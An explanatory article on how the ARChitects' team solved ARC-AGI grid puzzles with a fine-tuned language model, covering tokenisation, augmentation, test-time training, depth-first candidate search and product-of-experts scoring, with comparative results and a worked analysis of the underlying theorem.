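# The ARChitects' product-of-experts method for ARC-AGI puzzles

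## The puzzles, the contest and the team

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published in 2019 to test whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. People can solve most of the puzzles without practice, but AI systems did badly on them for about five years. A team called the ARChitects won first prize in the 2024 ARC Prize contest with a language model that proposes several answers to a puzzle and then scores each one on rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of the same puzzle. The best systems have since come close to saturating the benchmark, according to *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026). The ARChitects' method is still worth studying because it used a fairly small model on cheap hardware, and much of its score came from the procedure around the model.

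### One puzzle, and the format

One of the simplest tasks in the set is a85d4709. Its input is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row. In the output, each row has one of three colours, depending on whether its grey cell was on the left, in the middle or on the right. The solver must work out this rule from a few example pairs of input and output grids, then draw the output for one more input.

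Even here, the examples don't determine a single rule. Beger and colleagues point out that one published program for generating more puzzles of this type extends the rule to wider grids by splitting the width into three regions and colouring each row by the region that holds the odd cell. That rule also fits every example, but a solver would have little reason to think of it. A good solver therefore needs some sense of which rules a puzzle-maker is likely to have had in mind, as well as the ability to fit the examples.

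Other tasks look very different from this one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) includes examples that require removing noise from a picture, extending a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle, and picking out the shape that appears most often. All tasks share the same format. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. A task has 3.3 example pairs on average and usually one test input, occasionally two or three. The solver has to choose the output's height and width as well as its contents. Only an exact match counts, so one wrong cell in several hundred makes the answer incorrect.

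Chollet originally allowed three tries. Later contests allow two, so the usual measure is two-guess accuracy, the share of tasks for which one of two submitted answers is exactly right. Under the rule in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the final score is an average over test outputs, so a solver can get credit for part of a task. This presumably explains the half points in the ARChitects' scores.

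The benchmark has 400 public training tasks and a public evaluation set of 400 harder tasks, which researchers use for development. A private evaluation set of 100 hidden tasks decides the contest. When announcing the 2024 winners, ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that runs the contest, noted that the private set had not changed since 2019 and that roughly 10,000 submissions had already run against it, which creates some risk of overfitting. It also reported anecdotal evidence that the evaluation sets differ in difficulty and that their scores are therefore not directly comparable.

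### What Chollet meant to measure

Chollet's complaint was that AI research rewarded skill at fixed tasks, and that a developer can buy skill. With enough training data, or enough built-in knowledge, a system can play chess very well and still be unable to learn anything else. He proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights and averages, his formula gives each task a contribution of

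(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty here is roughly how far the behaviour the test requires departs from the simplest behaviour that fits the training examples. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in as it learns. Two systems with the same score can differ greatly by this measure if one needed a thousand times more practice.

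Every evaluation task should therefore be new to the solver and to its developers, who could otherwise write the solution in by hand. Each task includes only a few examples, which limits the solver's experience. The tasks presuppose only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the notion of an object, small-number arithmetic and basic geometry. Children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' technical report. The tasks are not easy for everyone, however. In a study by LeGris and colleagues, the average participant solved 60.2% of the public evaluation tasks, although 97.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one participant.

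In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to approach the benchmark. Deep learning relied on many examples of the same problem, but each problem here came with about three. He expected progress to come from program synthesis, in which software searches for a short program that turns every example input into its output. Large language models looked like an extreme case of the approach he objected to, since they are trained on enormous amounts of text and do best on problems that resemble it. Their scores were at first consistent with his view. In 2024, with one guess per puzzle, GPT-4o scored 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% on the semi-private set, another collection of puzzles that ARC Prize uses to check commercial models.

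The ARChitects, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, explain the same failures differently. In *The LLM ARChitect*, their write-up of the contest entry, they argue that language models often have the abilities the puzzles require, but that poor conditions keep those abilities from showing. One such condition is that ordinary models split text in a way that can merge neighbouring digits into a single unit, which makes the cells of a grid harder to distinguish. Another is that a text model has no built-in grasp of two dimensions, so it may give a low probability to an answer with an important vertical line, yet have far less trouble once someone turns the puzzle on its side. This view explains most of the choices they made, though whether their results support it is a question for later.

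### How a language model answers a grid puzzle

Software splits text into units called tokens before a language model processes it. In ordinary prose a token is a word or part of one, but in the ARChitects' format each grid cell is one token. The model receives the example pairs and the test input as one string, row by row, and continues it with an output grid. Such models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and each token depends only on those before it. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, such as 97% to red and 2% to green.

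The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. If p is the puzzle and the answer s consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, then

P(s | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Such products shrink quickly as grids grow. The median height and width in Chollet's dataset are nine and ten cells. On a grid of that size, a model that gives each correct cell a probability of 99% gives the complete correct grid a probability of only about 40%. On a 30-by-30 grid, the probability falls to about one in 8,500. In practice, a model tends to be uncertain about only a few cells. In the grey-cell puzzle, once the first cell of a row has its colour, a competent model will fill in the other two with near certainty, so the row involves one real decision instead of three.

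The ARChitects use these numbers in two ways, both with the same model. They have the model generate answers, and they also give it finished answers and calculate the probability it assigns to each.

They also train the model twice, first with fine-tuning and then with test-time training. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. Test-time training means fine-tuning the model on a new puzzle's example pairs before it answers that puzzle. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, credit Jack Cole with first suggesting this for ARC. Cole led MindsAI, the team the ARChitects spent the autumn of 2024 trying to overtake.

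Producing the output grid directly, as this model does, is called transduction. In the alternative, induction, the solver first writes an explicit rule, usually as a program, and then runs it on the test input. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two using the same starting model and the same synthetic training puzzles. The overall solve rates were similar, but each approach failed on most of the puzzles the other solved, and this held when they retrained the models from different random starting points. Induction did better on exact computation and on rules that combine several ideas, while transduction did better on fuzzier perceptual rules.

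The more important difference for the ARChitects is that an inductive solver can check its programs. It can run each one on the example pairs and discard it if it fails to reproduce them. This check is useful but imperfect: in Li and colleagues' experiments, about 9% of the programs that passed still gave a wrong answer on the test input. A transductive solver always produces an answer but has no comparable way to tell whether it is correct. The ARChitects' scoring step is an attempt to provide one.

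### ARC Prize 2024

Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the contest in June 2024 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, with a prize pool of more than a million dollars. It was best known for its grand prize for reaching 85% on the private set. The best score before the contest was about 34%.

The contest gave each submission up to 12 hours of computing time and no internet access, which ruled out calls to commercial models. ARC Prize (2024) defended both limits the day after the launch, arguing that without a cap on computation a brute-force search could pass for intelligence, and that cutting the connection made cheating and leaks less likely. Ryan Greenblatt got 42% on the public evaluation set with a method built on GPT-4o, but it needed both the internet and more than 12 hours, so he could not run it on the private set, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On the “ARC-AGI”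 $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. Accounts of the hardware differ slightly. The organisers mention a single P100 graphics processor, while the ARChitects report using two Nvidia T4s, which limited their model to 16 gigabytes of memory. They split the hidden tasks into two halves and ran one half on each card, which left around 14 minutes per puzzle for everything, including the last round of training.

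Submissions closed on 10 November 2024, with 1,430 teams in the final count. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, and the ARChitects were next with 53.5%. But only open-source entries could win, and teams had until 24 November to publish, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024). MindsAI chose not to release its code. First prize, $25,000, therefore went to the ARChitects, well clear of the next two teams at 40%. The grand prize went unclaimed. (Franzen and colleagues speak of "second place" in their write-up, which matches their position by score.)

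The ARChitects had another run in progress when the contest closed. It finished too late to count but scored 56.5%, above MindsAI. The main change was that the team had added 200,000 synthetic puzzles from Li and colleagues to the training data. The gaps between the top scores amount to two or three puzzles out of a hundred, so the order at the top means little. The improvement from 34% is more significant, and both leading teams achieved it with transductive models and test-time training.

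### The team and its two papers

Daniel Franzen and Jan Disselhoff, both of Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, built the contest entry. David Hartmann of the cloud-computing company Lambda joined them as an equal author on the papers, and Lambda lent the team a server with eight high-end processors. Franzen's doctoral work is on equivariant neural networks, whose outputs change predictably when their inputs are transformed, for example by rotation, and the team's method also uses symmetry throughout.

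*The LLM ARChitect*, the 2024 write-up, describes the entry as it ran on Kaggle. The team wanted to win, so it trained on nearly all the available data. The model that scored 53.5% was trained on all 400 public evaluation tasks, so only the private set remained as a clean test. The team publicly released the winning notebook and the trained model. *Product of Experts with LLMs*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, is a refined and more careful version. This time the team trained only on fresh examples of the 400 public training tasks and scored 71.6% on the public evaluation set, which was kept out of training. The paper also adds a mathematical argument for the scoring rule and much fuller comparisons.

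The 53.5% score and the ICML figure of 71.6% come from different puzzles, training data and computing limits, and ARC Prize says the two puzzle sets may not be equally hard. The 18-point difference is therefore not a measure of how much the method improved in the few months between them.

### The method in outline

Everything in the method depends on augmentation, the team's term for a reversible change to a task that should leave its logic intact. Turn the grey-cell puzzle by a quarter and each column now holds one grey cell, whose height decides the colour of the column. The puzzle is the same for a person. For a model that writes row by row it is a different job, because the very first row of the answer now depends on all three grey cells. Each such version of a task is a view. The steps run as follows:

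1. Train. The team fine-tunes an open language model of about eight billion parameters on a large number of ARC-style puzzles, in many views.
2. Adapt. When new puzzles arrive, the system trains the model briefly on their example pairs. The contest entry did this for a whole batch of hidden tasks at once, the ICML version for each task separately.
3. Propose. The model works through several views of the puzzle, and a depth-first search collects every complete answer whose probability in some view exceeds a fixed threshold. After undoing the rotations and recolourings, the system has a short list of candidates.
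4. Score. The model computes the probability of each candidate in every one of a set of views, the system multiplies these probabilities together, and the two candidates with the highest products become the two guesses.

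## Training the model and searching for candidate answers

### Turning a grid into tokens

Before training, the team replaced the model's vocabulary. Most language models get theirs from byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters, turns the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. This splits numbers inconsistently. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give the example that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not. If digits stand for colours, a row of cells written as 710 would then be one token, while a row written as 711 would be two or three. Because rows of the same width could have different numbers of tokens, cells in the same column would no longer be a fixed distance apart in the sequence.

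Singh and Strouse measured how much such splits matter in addition. GPT-3.5 cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Writing the number as 8,302,080 makes the groups start from the right, and this alone raised the model's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. With groups formed from the left, accuracy was lowest, at about 8%, when the sum had more digits than either of the numbers added, because the groups in the answer didn't line up with those in the question. The errors on those problems nearly always included the fourth digit, the first one after a group boundary. Grid puzzles depend on alignment at least as much as addition does.

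The ARChitects prevented digits from being merged into single tokens by cutting the vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64. Ten digits encode the colours, a line break ends each row, and the letters I and O mark the start of an input or output grid. Three control tokens mark the beginning of the text, the end of an output and padding. The other 48 are the remaining letters of the alphabet, in upper and lower case, which appear once before the first example and carry no information about the puzzle. Franzen and colleagues were surprised that this prefix slightly improved the results, and suspect that the model learns to use it as working space.

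In this format a 30-by-30 grid takes 930 tokens, so a task with three example pairs and only full-size grids takes about 7,450. For the contest, the team considered only models that could handle at least 8,000 tokens. The smaller vocabulary also saves memory, since a model stores a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary. Its effect on the score is unknown, because the team measured its gains from a model that already had the smaller vocabulary.

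### Augmentations and the 16 views

The team augments a task by applying one of the eight symmetries of a square (four rotations, each with or without a reflection), swapping the colours, and changing the order of the example pairs. Every grid in the task gets the same symmetry and recolouring, which preserves the puzzle's logic. If the program rotated only one pair of the grey-cell puzzle by a quarter turn, that pair would contradict the others.

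Franzen and colleagues write an augmentation as a function φ and require that

P(s | p) = P(φ(s) | φ(p))

Here P is the true probability that s is the answer to puzzle p. Rotating the puzzle and the answer together should not change this probability. A perfect solver would satisfy this equation exactly, but a language model satisfies it only roughly.

Ten colours allow more than 3.6 million recolourings, and the team draws new ones at every stage, so the model almost never receives the same view twice. For the search, the ICML version uses 16 views of each task. Each of the eight symmetries appears twice, with a different random recolouring and example order each time.

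### Fine-tuning with adapters

The team tried several open models and got the best results from Nvidia's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base. It also reports results for Meta's smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Fine-tuning even the smaller model in full takes a lot of memory, because the training program has to store several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts.

The ARChitects therefore used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying its inputs by large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W₀, as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

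W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B, which together form an adapter. The rank, r, limits how complicated the change to W₀ can be. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while training an adapter of rank 32 adjusts about 262,000. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. Because the adapter is small and separate, a program can replace it with another, which is convenient when every puzzle gets its own.

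Hu and colleagues found that a LoRA rank of one or two can be enough to adapt GPT-3. The ARChitects used a rank of 256 for the initial fine-tuning and put adapters on every layer, including the one that holds the token vectors. This is a much larger change than LoRA usually makes, presumably because the model had to learn a new kind of input as well as a new task. They also stored the fixed weights at four bits each, so eight billion of them take up about four gigabytes.

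During this training the model gets feedback only on output grids, starting with the second example, because nobody could predict the input grids, or the first output before seeing an example of how inputs change. The ICML version of the larger model trained for 98 hours on one H100 processor, with 1,200 passes over 400 tasks. With one new version of each task per pass, that makes 480,000 puzzles. The Llama model trained for 15 hours, with 368 passes, so the two models differ in training as well as size.

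### The training puzzles

All of those puzzles came from RE-ARC, a set of programs that Hodel wrote by hand for the 400 public training tasks and described in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024). Each program generates at least 10,000 new example pairs for one task. A second program for the same task computes the correct output from any valid input, and Hodel uses it to throw out faulty examples.

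The generated examples are more varied than Chollet's. If a task's original examples all have ten columns but the rule doesn't need ten, Hodel's program varies the width. Some of the generated examples are much easier than the originals and some are much harder. Hodel wanted most people who knew only the original examples to be able to solve any generated one within three guesses, though this isn't guaranteed. RE-ARC contains no new rules, so a model trained on it gets a lot of practice at the 400 existing rules but must rely on what it can carry over from them to solve tasks with other rules.

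The contest models trained on a wider range of puzzles. The one that scored 53.5% trained on about 294,000 RE-ARC puzzles, 51,000 augmented versions of the public evaluation tasks, and 23,000 versions of the 176 tasks in ConceptARC, a set by Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell that groups puzzles by basic spatial and semantic concepts. For its late run, the team added synthetic puzzles from ARC-Heavy, which Li and colleagues produced with language models.

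For the ICML paper, the team dropped all its training data except RE-ARC to avoid what it calls conceptual leakage. Someone who writes new ARC-style puzzles, or has a language model write them, may well reproduce the idea behind an evaluation puzzle without copying any of its grids. A model trained on such puzzles has already seen that idea, so its score is a weaker measure of how well it handles new rules. Some overlap remains by design, since Chollet's own training and evaluation tasks draw on the same basic notions of objects, counting and geometry.

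### Training again on the puzzle at hand

Test-time training got its name from work on photographs. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted image classifiers to cope with pictures unlike those they had trained on, such as noisy or blurred ones. Their program rotated each new picture by a multiple of 90 degrees, had the network predict the angle, and adjusted the network according to the error. The network then classified the picture. The adjustment didn't require the picture's label because the program already knew the angle of rotation.

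Each ARC puzzle comes with a few example pairs with correct outputs, which are better to train on than made-up exercises. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes how MindsAI used them. The program treats one example pair as the test and the remaining pairs as its examples. It makes more of these small puzzles by recolouring, rotating and reordering them, trains the model on them briefly, and then has it predict the real answer. An early version won the 2023 ARCathon, an earlier ARC competition. At that time, according to *ARC Prize 2024*, no transductive system that kept its weights fixed had scored above 11%.

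Cole and Osman use a puzzle to explain why training on the examples helps. The answer is the colour of the one line that doesn't cross any other. A solver might first guess that it is the colour of the thinnest line, perhaps because that fits the first few examples. It then looks for thin lines and misses the evidence about crossings. Training on the examples penalises the wrong guess and changes the model before it reaches the test input.

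Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) made the technique widely known in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* and tested which parts of it matter. On 80 evaluation tasks, it raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model about sixfold. Without rotations and the other transformations, the model solved 55% fewer tasks than with the full procedure. It solved 38% fewer when trained on isolated pairs instead of small puzzles with examples of their own, and 24% fewer when all tasks shared one adapter.

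In the ARChitects' ICML version, each task gets a new rank-32 adapter, trained for 64 steps, with one augmented version of the task's examples per step. The model reads the pairs in sequence and is trained to predict their outputs, so the later pairs test what it has inferred from the earlier ones. Reshuffling changes which pairs come later. The training doesn't use the hidden answer. With the larger model, training takes about 51 seconds per task on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Each new task starts from the model as it was after the initial fine-tuning.

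The contest entry had no time for that, so it trained one adapter of rank 64 on each half of the hidden tasks, again using only their visible examples. Even this took an estimated 5 hours and 20 minutes of the 12 available. Franzen and colleagues did try separate adapters and report that these raised the score only slightly. This is a smaller effect than the 24% loss that Akyürek and colleagues measured. Their model was much smaller, which may account for some of the difference, but neither team tested this.

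### The depth-first search

After this second round of training, the model has to propose answers, and the usual methods have drawbacks. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable next token, so it produces only one answer per view. That answer may have a very low probability as a whole, since a likely first cell can lead to a string of unlikely ones. Stochastic sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. This gives more variety, but it often repeats answers and can easily miss a good one. If the right answer has a probability of 10%, it takes 22 complete draws to have a 90% chance of getting it at least once.

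The ARChitects instead collect every answer whose probability exceeds a threshold T, which they set at 9% for their main results. They use a depth-first search, which builds an answer token by token and keeps a running product of the probabilities. At each step, the search drops every possible next token that would push the product below T. It follows one of the remaining tokens until the grid is complete or no continuation stays above the threshold, then returns to the most recent step with untried tokens above the threshold and follows another.

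Suppose that a model is practically certain about every cell of an answer except two. For the first it gives red a probability of 0.80, blue 0.15 and all other colours together 0.05. The probabilities for the second cell depend on the choice at the first:

| First cell | Second cell | Running product | With T = 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, 0.80 | likelier colour, 0.85 | 0.68 | kept |
| red, 0.80 | runner-up, 0.12 | 0.096 | kept |
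| blue, 0.15 | one colour, 0.50 | 0.075 | cut |
| blue, 0.15 | another colour, 0.50 | 0.075 | cut |
| any other, 0.05 | not explored | at most 0.05 | cut at the first cell |

Blue passes at the first cell, where the product is 0.15, but fails at the second, which splits that probability evenly. The search returns two candidates, with probabilities of 0.68 and 0.096. The weaker one narrowly passes, since a third doubtful cell at 0.90 would have lowered it to 0.086, below the cutoff.

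The search can safely drop a path once its probability falls below 9%, because each further step multiplies that probability by at most 1 and so can't raise it. Within one view, the search therefore finds every answer above the threshold, which greedy and stochastic sampling don't guarantee.

The threshold also limits the number of candidates. The probabilities of all possible answers in a view add up to at most 1, so at most 11 answers per view can each have a probability above 9%. Sixteen views could produce up to 176 different candidates, but the average was 9.3 per task. Often a single answer has most of the probability, and different views lead to the same grid, which the program counts only once.

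Two shortcuts keep the search fast. If the model gives no color a high probability in many cells of a view, every path soon falls below the threshold, and the program can abandon that view without writing out a full grid. From the second view on, the program starts with the best candidate so far, converted to the new view. The model can process this finished text in one pass, which is much quicker than generating it token by token, and the search then only has to explore the places where the answer might differ.

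### Comparison with other samplers

Franzen and colleagues compared several ways of generating candidates on the 400 public evaluation tasks, using the larger model, the same kinds of views and one RTX 4090. Coverage is the share of tasks whose candidates include the right answer. Beam search, the other established method, extends a fixed number of promising partial answers in parallel, four in the version shown here. "Stochastic, 4×" means four random draws per view.

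| Method | Coverage | Candidates per task | Generation time, all tasks (h:min) | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 70.8% | 6.7 | 9:39 | 7.0 GB |
| Stochastic, 4× | 77.3% | 17.6 | 39:47 | 7.0 GB |
| Beam search, 4× | 79.0% | 34.7 | 37:36 | 14.0 GB |
| Depth-first, T = 20% | 73.5% | 4.9 | 5:58 | 7.3 GB |
| Depth-first, T = 9% | 76.0% | 9.3 | 9:32 | 7.3 GB |
| Depth-first, T = 0.5% | 83.5% | 84.7 | 80:56 | 7.3 GB |

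In the greedy row, 16 views of a puzzle gave almost seven different answers on average, whereas a model that treated all views alike would give the same answer every time. This inconsistency helps at this stage, because the right answer becomes a candidate if the model favours it in just one view.

The search at 9% finds the right answer for about 21 more tasks than greedy sampling, in about the same time. Stochastic sampling with four draws per view solves about five more tasks than the search, but takes four times as long and returns nearly twice as many candidates. The extra candidates are mostly wrong, and scoring them later takes more time. At 20%, the search beats greedy sampling with fewer candidates and in less than two thirds of the time. Greedy sampling has to return a candidate for every view, however improbable, whereas the search can return none.

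The comparison with beam search is less reliable. Unsloth, the software library the team used for its other experiments, doesn't include beam search, so the beam search runs used different software. Franzen and colleagues warn that this may account for some of the gap in speed, but they still expect beam search to be slower overall because it returns so many wrong candidates. Beam search also uses more memory because it has to store intermediate results for all four partial answers at once, while a depth-first search stores them for only one. The 14 gigabytes that beam search used would have left little room on the contest's 16-gigabyte cards.

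Coverage rises from 73.5% to 83.5% as the threshold T falls from 20% to 0.5%. One sentence in the ICML paper instead describes the number of tasks covered as "monotonically increasing in T". This must be a slip, since a lower threshold can only add candidates, and the paper's measurements show the same.

Franzen and colleagues found thresholds between 5% and 20% a reasonable compromise on the public tasks and chose 9% because it took about as long as greedy sampling. In the contest, thresholds of up to 20% worked better and saved time. Lowering the threshold from 9% to 0.5% adds the right answer to the candidates for another 30 tasks, but generation takes more than eight times as long. For 66 of the 400 tasks, the right answer's probability is still below 0.5% in all 16 views. For the rest, the right answer is one of about 85 candidates on average, of which the rules allow two to be submitted.

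## Choosing an answer by scoring it from many views

The search leaves about nine candidates per task, and the ARChitects can submit only two. The simplest rule is to submit the two with the highest probability in the search. In their contest write-up, Franzen and colleagues tried this on 100 public evaluation tasks that they had kept out of training. The right answer was among the candidates for 80 tasks, but this rule solved only 60.5, so it missed about a quarter of the right answers the search had found.

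### Why the likeliest answer in one view can be wrong

An autoregressive model has to choose the colour of the first cell even if the right choice depends on something it would only work out later. In Sudoku, an extreme case, the model may need to solve the whole puzzle internally before it can fill in the first cell, as Franzen and colleagues note in the ICML paper. If it gets that cell wrong, it can't go back and has to continue a grid that contains a mistake. Its training doesn't prepare it for this, because the grids it learned to continue were all correct.

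The final probability may not reveal the mistake. Suppose the model gives a wrong first cell a probability of 0.6, and all the other cells then follow from it with near certainty. The wrong grid has a probability of almost 0.6, and the right one can have at most 0.4.

Cole and Osman are more optimistic about this. They argue that a wrong path usually loses probability as it gets longer, because an unsure model spreads its probability over more tokens, though they grant that models are sometimes confidently wrong. Each account is plausible for a different kind of mistake. A wrong cell that clashes with the rest of the grid should make the model less certain about later cells, while one that fits a wrong but consistent rule won't clash with anything later in the grid.

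An answer's true probability is the same in every view, so two estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred can't both be close to it. The contest write-up gives an example of a candidate answer with a wrongly drawn line. The error barely affects the model's probabilities when the grid is transposed, but clearly affects them when the grid is rotated by 180 degrees. The team had trained the model on augmented puzzles, so they expected the probability of a correct answer to vary less between views than that of a wrong one. On their project page, Franzen and colleagues say that, in their experience, these models are better at evaluating answers than at generating them.

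### The product score

To score a candidate s for a puzzle p, the program applies each augmentation φ to both and has the model calculate the probability of the transformed answer. It then multiplies the results. If Q is the model's estimate of the true probability P, and there are m views, then

score(s) = Q(φ₁(s) | φ₁(p)) × Q(φ₂(s) | φ₂(p)) × … × Q(φₘ(s) | φₘ(p))

The two highest-scoring candidates become the two guesses. The program adds logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking and avoids extremely small numbers. The ICML version scores candidates with 16 new views instead of reusing those from the search.

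Made-up numbers for four views show how the product differs from simpler rules:

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | Maximum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.413 | 0.000165 |
| Right answer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.283 | 0.0063 |

The wrong answer has the higher maximum and the higher mean. The right answer has a product 38 times larger, entirely because of the fourth view. Lowering the wrong answer's score in that view from 0.001 to 0.0000001 would reduce its mean by less than 0.001 but divide its product by ten thousand.

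The same sensitivity can push a right answer below a wrong one. Suppose the right answer has probabilities of 0.70, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.0001, while a wrong one has 0.10, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.15. The products are about 0.00003 and 0.00018, so the wrong answer ranks higher, although three of the four views strongly favour the right one. This could happen if one view makes a puzzle much harder for the model. For example, if a puzzle with falling objects is given a half turn, its rule is still consistent, but the objects now rise, which may be less familiar. The second guess gives some protection, since the right answer is missed only if at least two wrong candidates outrank it.

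The method takes its name from Geoffrey Hinton's *Products of Experts* (1999), which proposed multiplying the probabilities of several models, each capturing one kind of regularity. In a model of English sentences, one expert might cover tense agreement and another number agreement between subject and verb. A sentence that breaks either rule gets a low probability overall. Hinton trained the experts together so that they would complement one another. The ARChitects use a single model, and their "experts" are its estimates in different views.

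### The theorem and its limits

Franzen and colleagues justify the product with a theorem that they take from Hinton. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far an estimate Q is from the true distribution P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) × log(P(s) / Q(s)), summed over all possible answers s

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If only one answer is correct, P gives it a probability of 1, and the formula reduces to −log Q(right answer). A small divergence then means that Q gives the right answer a high probability.

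The theorem is about the geometric mean of the views, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Writing Qⱼ(s) for the probability of s in view j, this combined estimate is

G(s) = (1/Z) × [Q₁(s) × Q₂(s) × … × Qₘ(s)]^(1/m)

where Z is the sum of the geometric means over all possible answers. Taking the m-th root and dividing by Z don't change the order of the candidates, so G ranks them exactly as the product does. The theorem states that

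KL(P‖G) = average of KL(P‖Qⱼ) over the views + log Z, with log Z ≤ 0

To prove this, we write log G(s) as the average of the log Qⱼ(s) minus log Z. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives the average divergence of the views plus log Z, so we only need to show that Z is at most 1. For any answer, the geometric mean of its probabilities across the views is no larger than their arithmetic mean. The arithmetic means sum to 1 over all answers because each view's probabilities do. Z is the sum of the geometric means, so it is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if all the views give identical probabilities.

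Heskes derived the same decomposition before Hinton, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, and called the gain from combining experts their "ambiguity". *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) explains that very different experts help most because they make Z small. Each expert can put a lot of probability on wrong answers, as long as different experts put it on different ones. In ARC, mistakes that depend on the order in which the model writes the cells should differ between views, so the product can remove them. But if the model has inferred the wrong rule for the puzzle, it may give the same wrong answer a high probability in every view. Z is then close to 1, and the product is no better than a single view.

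The theorem is also weaker than it may seem. Neither Hinton nor the ARChitects give the following example, but it shows how little the theorem promises. Take a puzzle with two possible answers and two views. In one view the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and in the other 0.5 and 0.5. The table shows the divergences, using natural logarithms, for each case of which answer is right:

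| Estimate | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two views' divergences | 0.399 | 1.498 |
| Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Normalised geometric mean (product) | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| Better single view | 0.105 | 0.693 |

In both cases, the product does better than the average view, as the theorem guarantees, but worse than the better single view. The theorem allows this because it compares the product only with the average, which is the expected result of picking a view at random, and nobody knows in advance which view is best.

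The example also shows that the theorem gives no reason to prefer the product to the arithmetic mean. The product assigns the first answer a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the mean, so it is closer to the truth only if the first answer is correct. Heskes points out that the arithmetic mean's divergence is also never larger than the average of the experts' divergences.

A smaller divergence also doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking. In this example the two rules choose the same answer and differ only in how much probability they give it. *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* (Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel, 2001) proved that arithmetic and geometric means always lead to the same choice when there are two classes and two classifiers. With more views or more candidates the choices can differ, as in the four-view example, and only measurements can show which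 rule does better on ARC puzzles.

### The selection rules compared

Franzen and colleagues tested four rules on the 400 public evaluation tasks, using the same model and the same 16 scoring views. The minimum rule ranks each candidate by its lowest probability in any view. The last four columns give two-guess accuracy:

| Threshold T | Coverage | Maximum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
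| 20% | 73.5% | 63.5% | 66.4% | 68.1% | 70.0% |
| 9% | 76.0% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.5% | 83.5% | 63.3% | 66.9% | 69.1% | 71.8% |

At the 9% threshold, the product solves 20 more tasks than the mean and about 32 more than the maximum. It also comes first with greedy sampling, stochastic sampling and beam search. The product therefore beats the mean on these puzzles, which Franzen and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict. The theorem predicts an advantage over a randomly chosen view. They write that the results clearly show this advantage, but their comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen view.

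The minimum uses only the view that gives an answer its lowest probability, yet it beats the mean at all three thresholds. This suggests that a very low probability in one view usually means the answer is wrong. The product does better still, presumably because it also uses the other 15 views.

In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) found instead that adding probabilities worked better than multiplying them, in experiments that included checking people's identities from frontal face, profile and voice. They attributed this to the sum's lower sensitivity to errors in the individual estimates. They called the product a severe rule because a single probability close to zero can rule out an answer. Their derivation of the product rule also assumes that the classifiers' inputs are independent once the correct class is known. Sixteen views of one puzzle all contain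 the same information, so the ARChitects can't rely on that argument. The case for the product is mostly empirical, and the team changed its selection rule in later work.

The contest write-up has a similar comparison with eight scoring views and three differently trained models. For each model, the product scored highest, 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points above the next best rule. The team trained two of the models on 300 of the public evaluation tasks and tested them on the other 100. For both, the product solved 12 more tasks than taking the two answers with the highest probabilities from the search. The team trained the third model only on RE-ARC and tested it on all 400 tasks, where the product's gain over the same rule was only 3.5 percentage points, from 51.0% to 54.5%. The ICML version of the method did much better with the same kind of training data, so the small gain may be due more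 to that particular model than to the rule.

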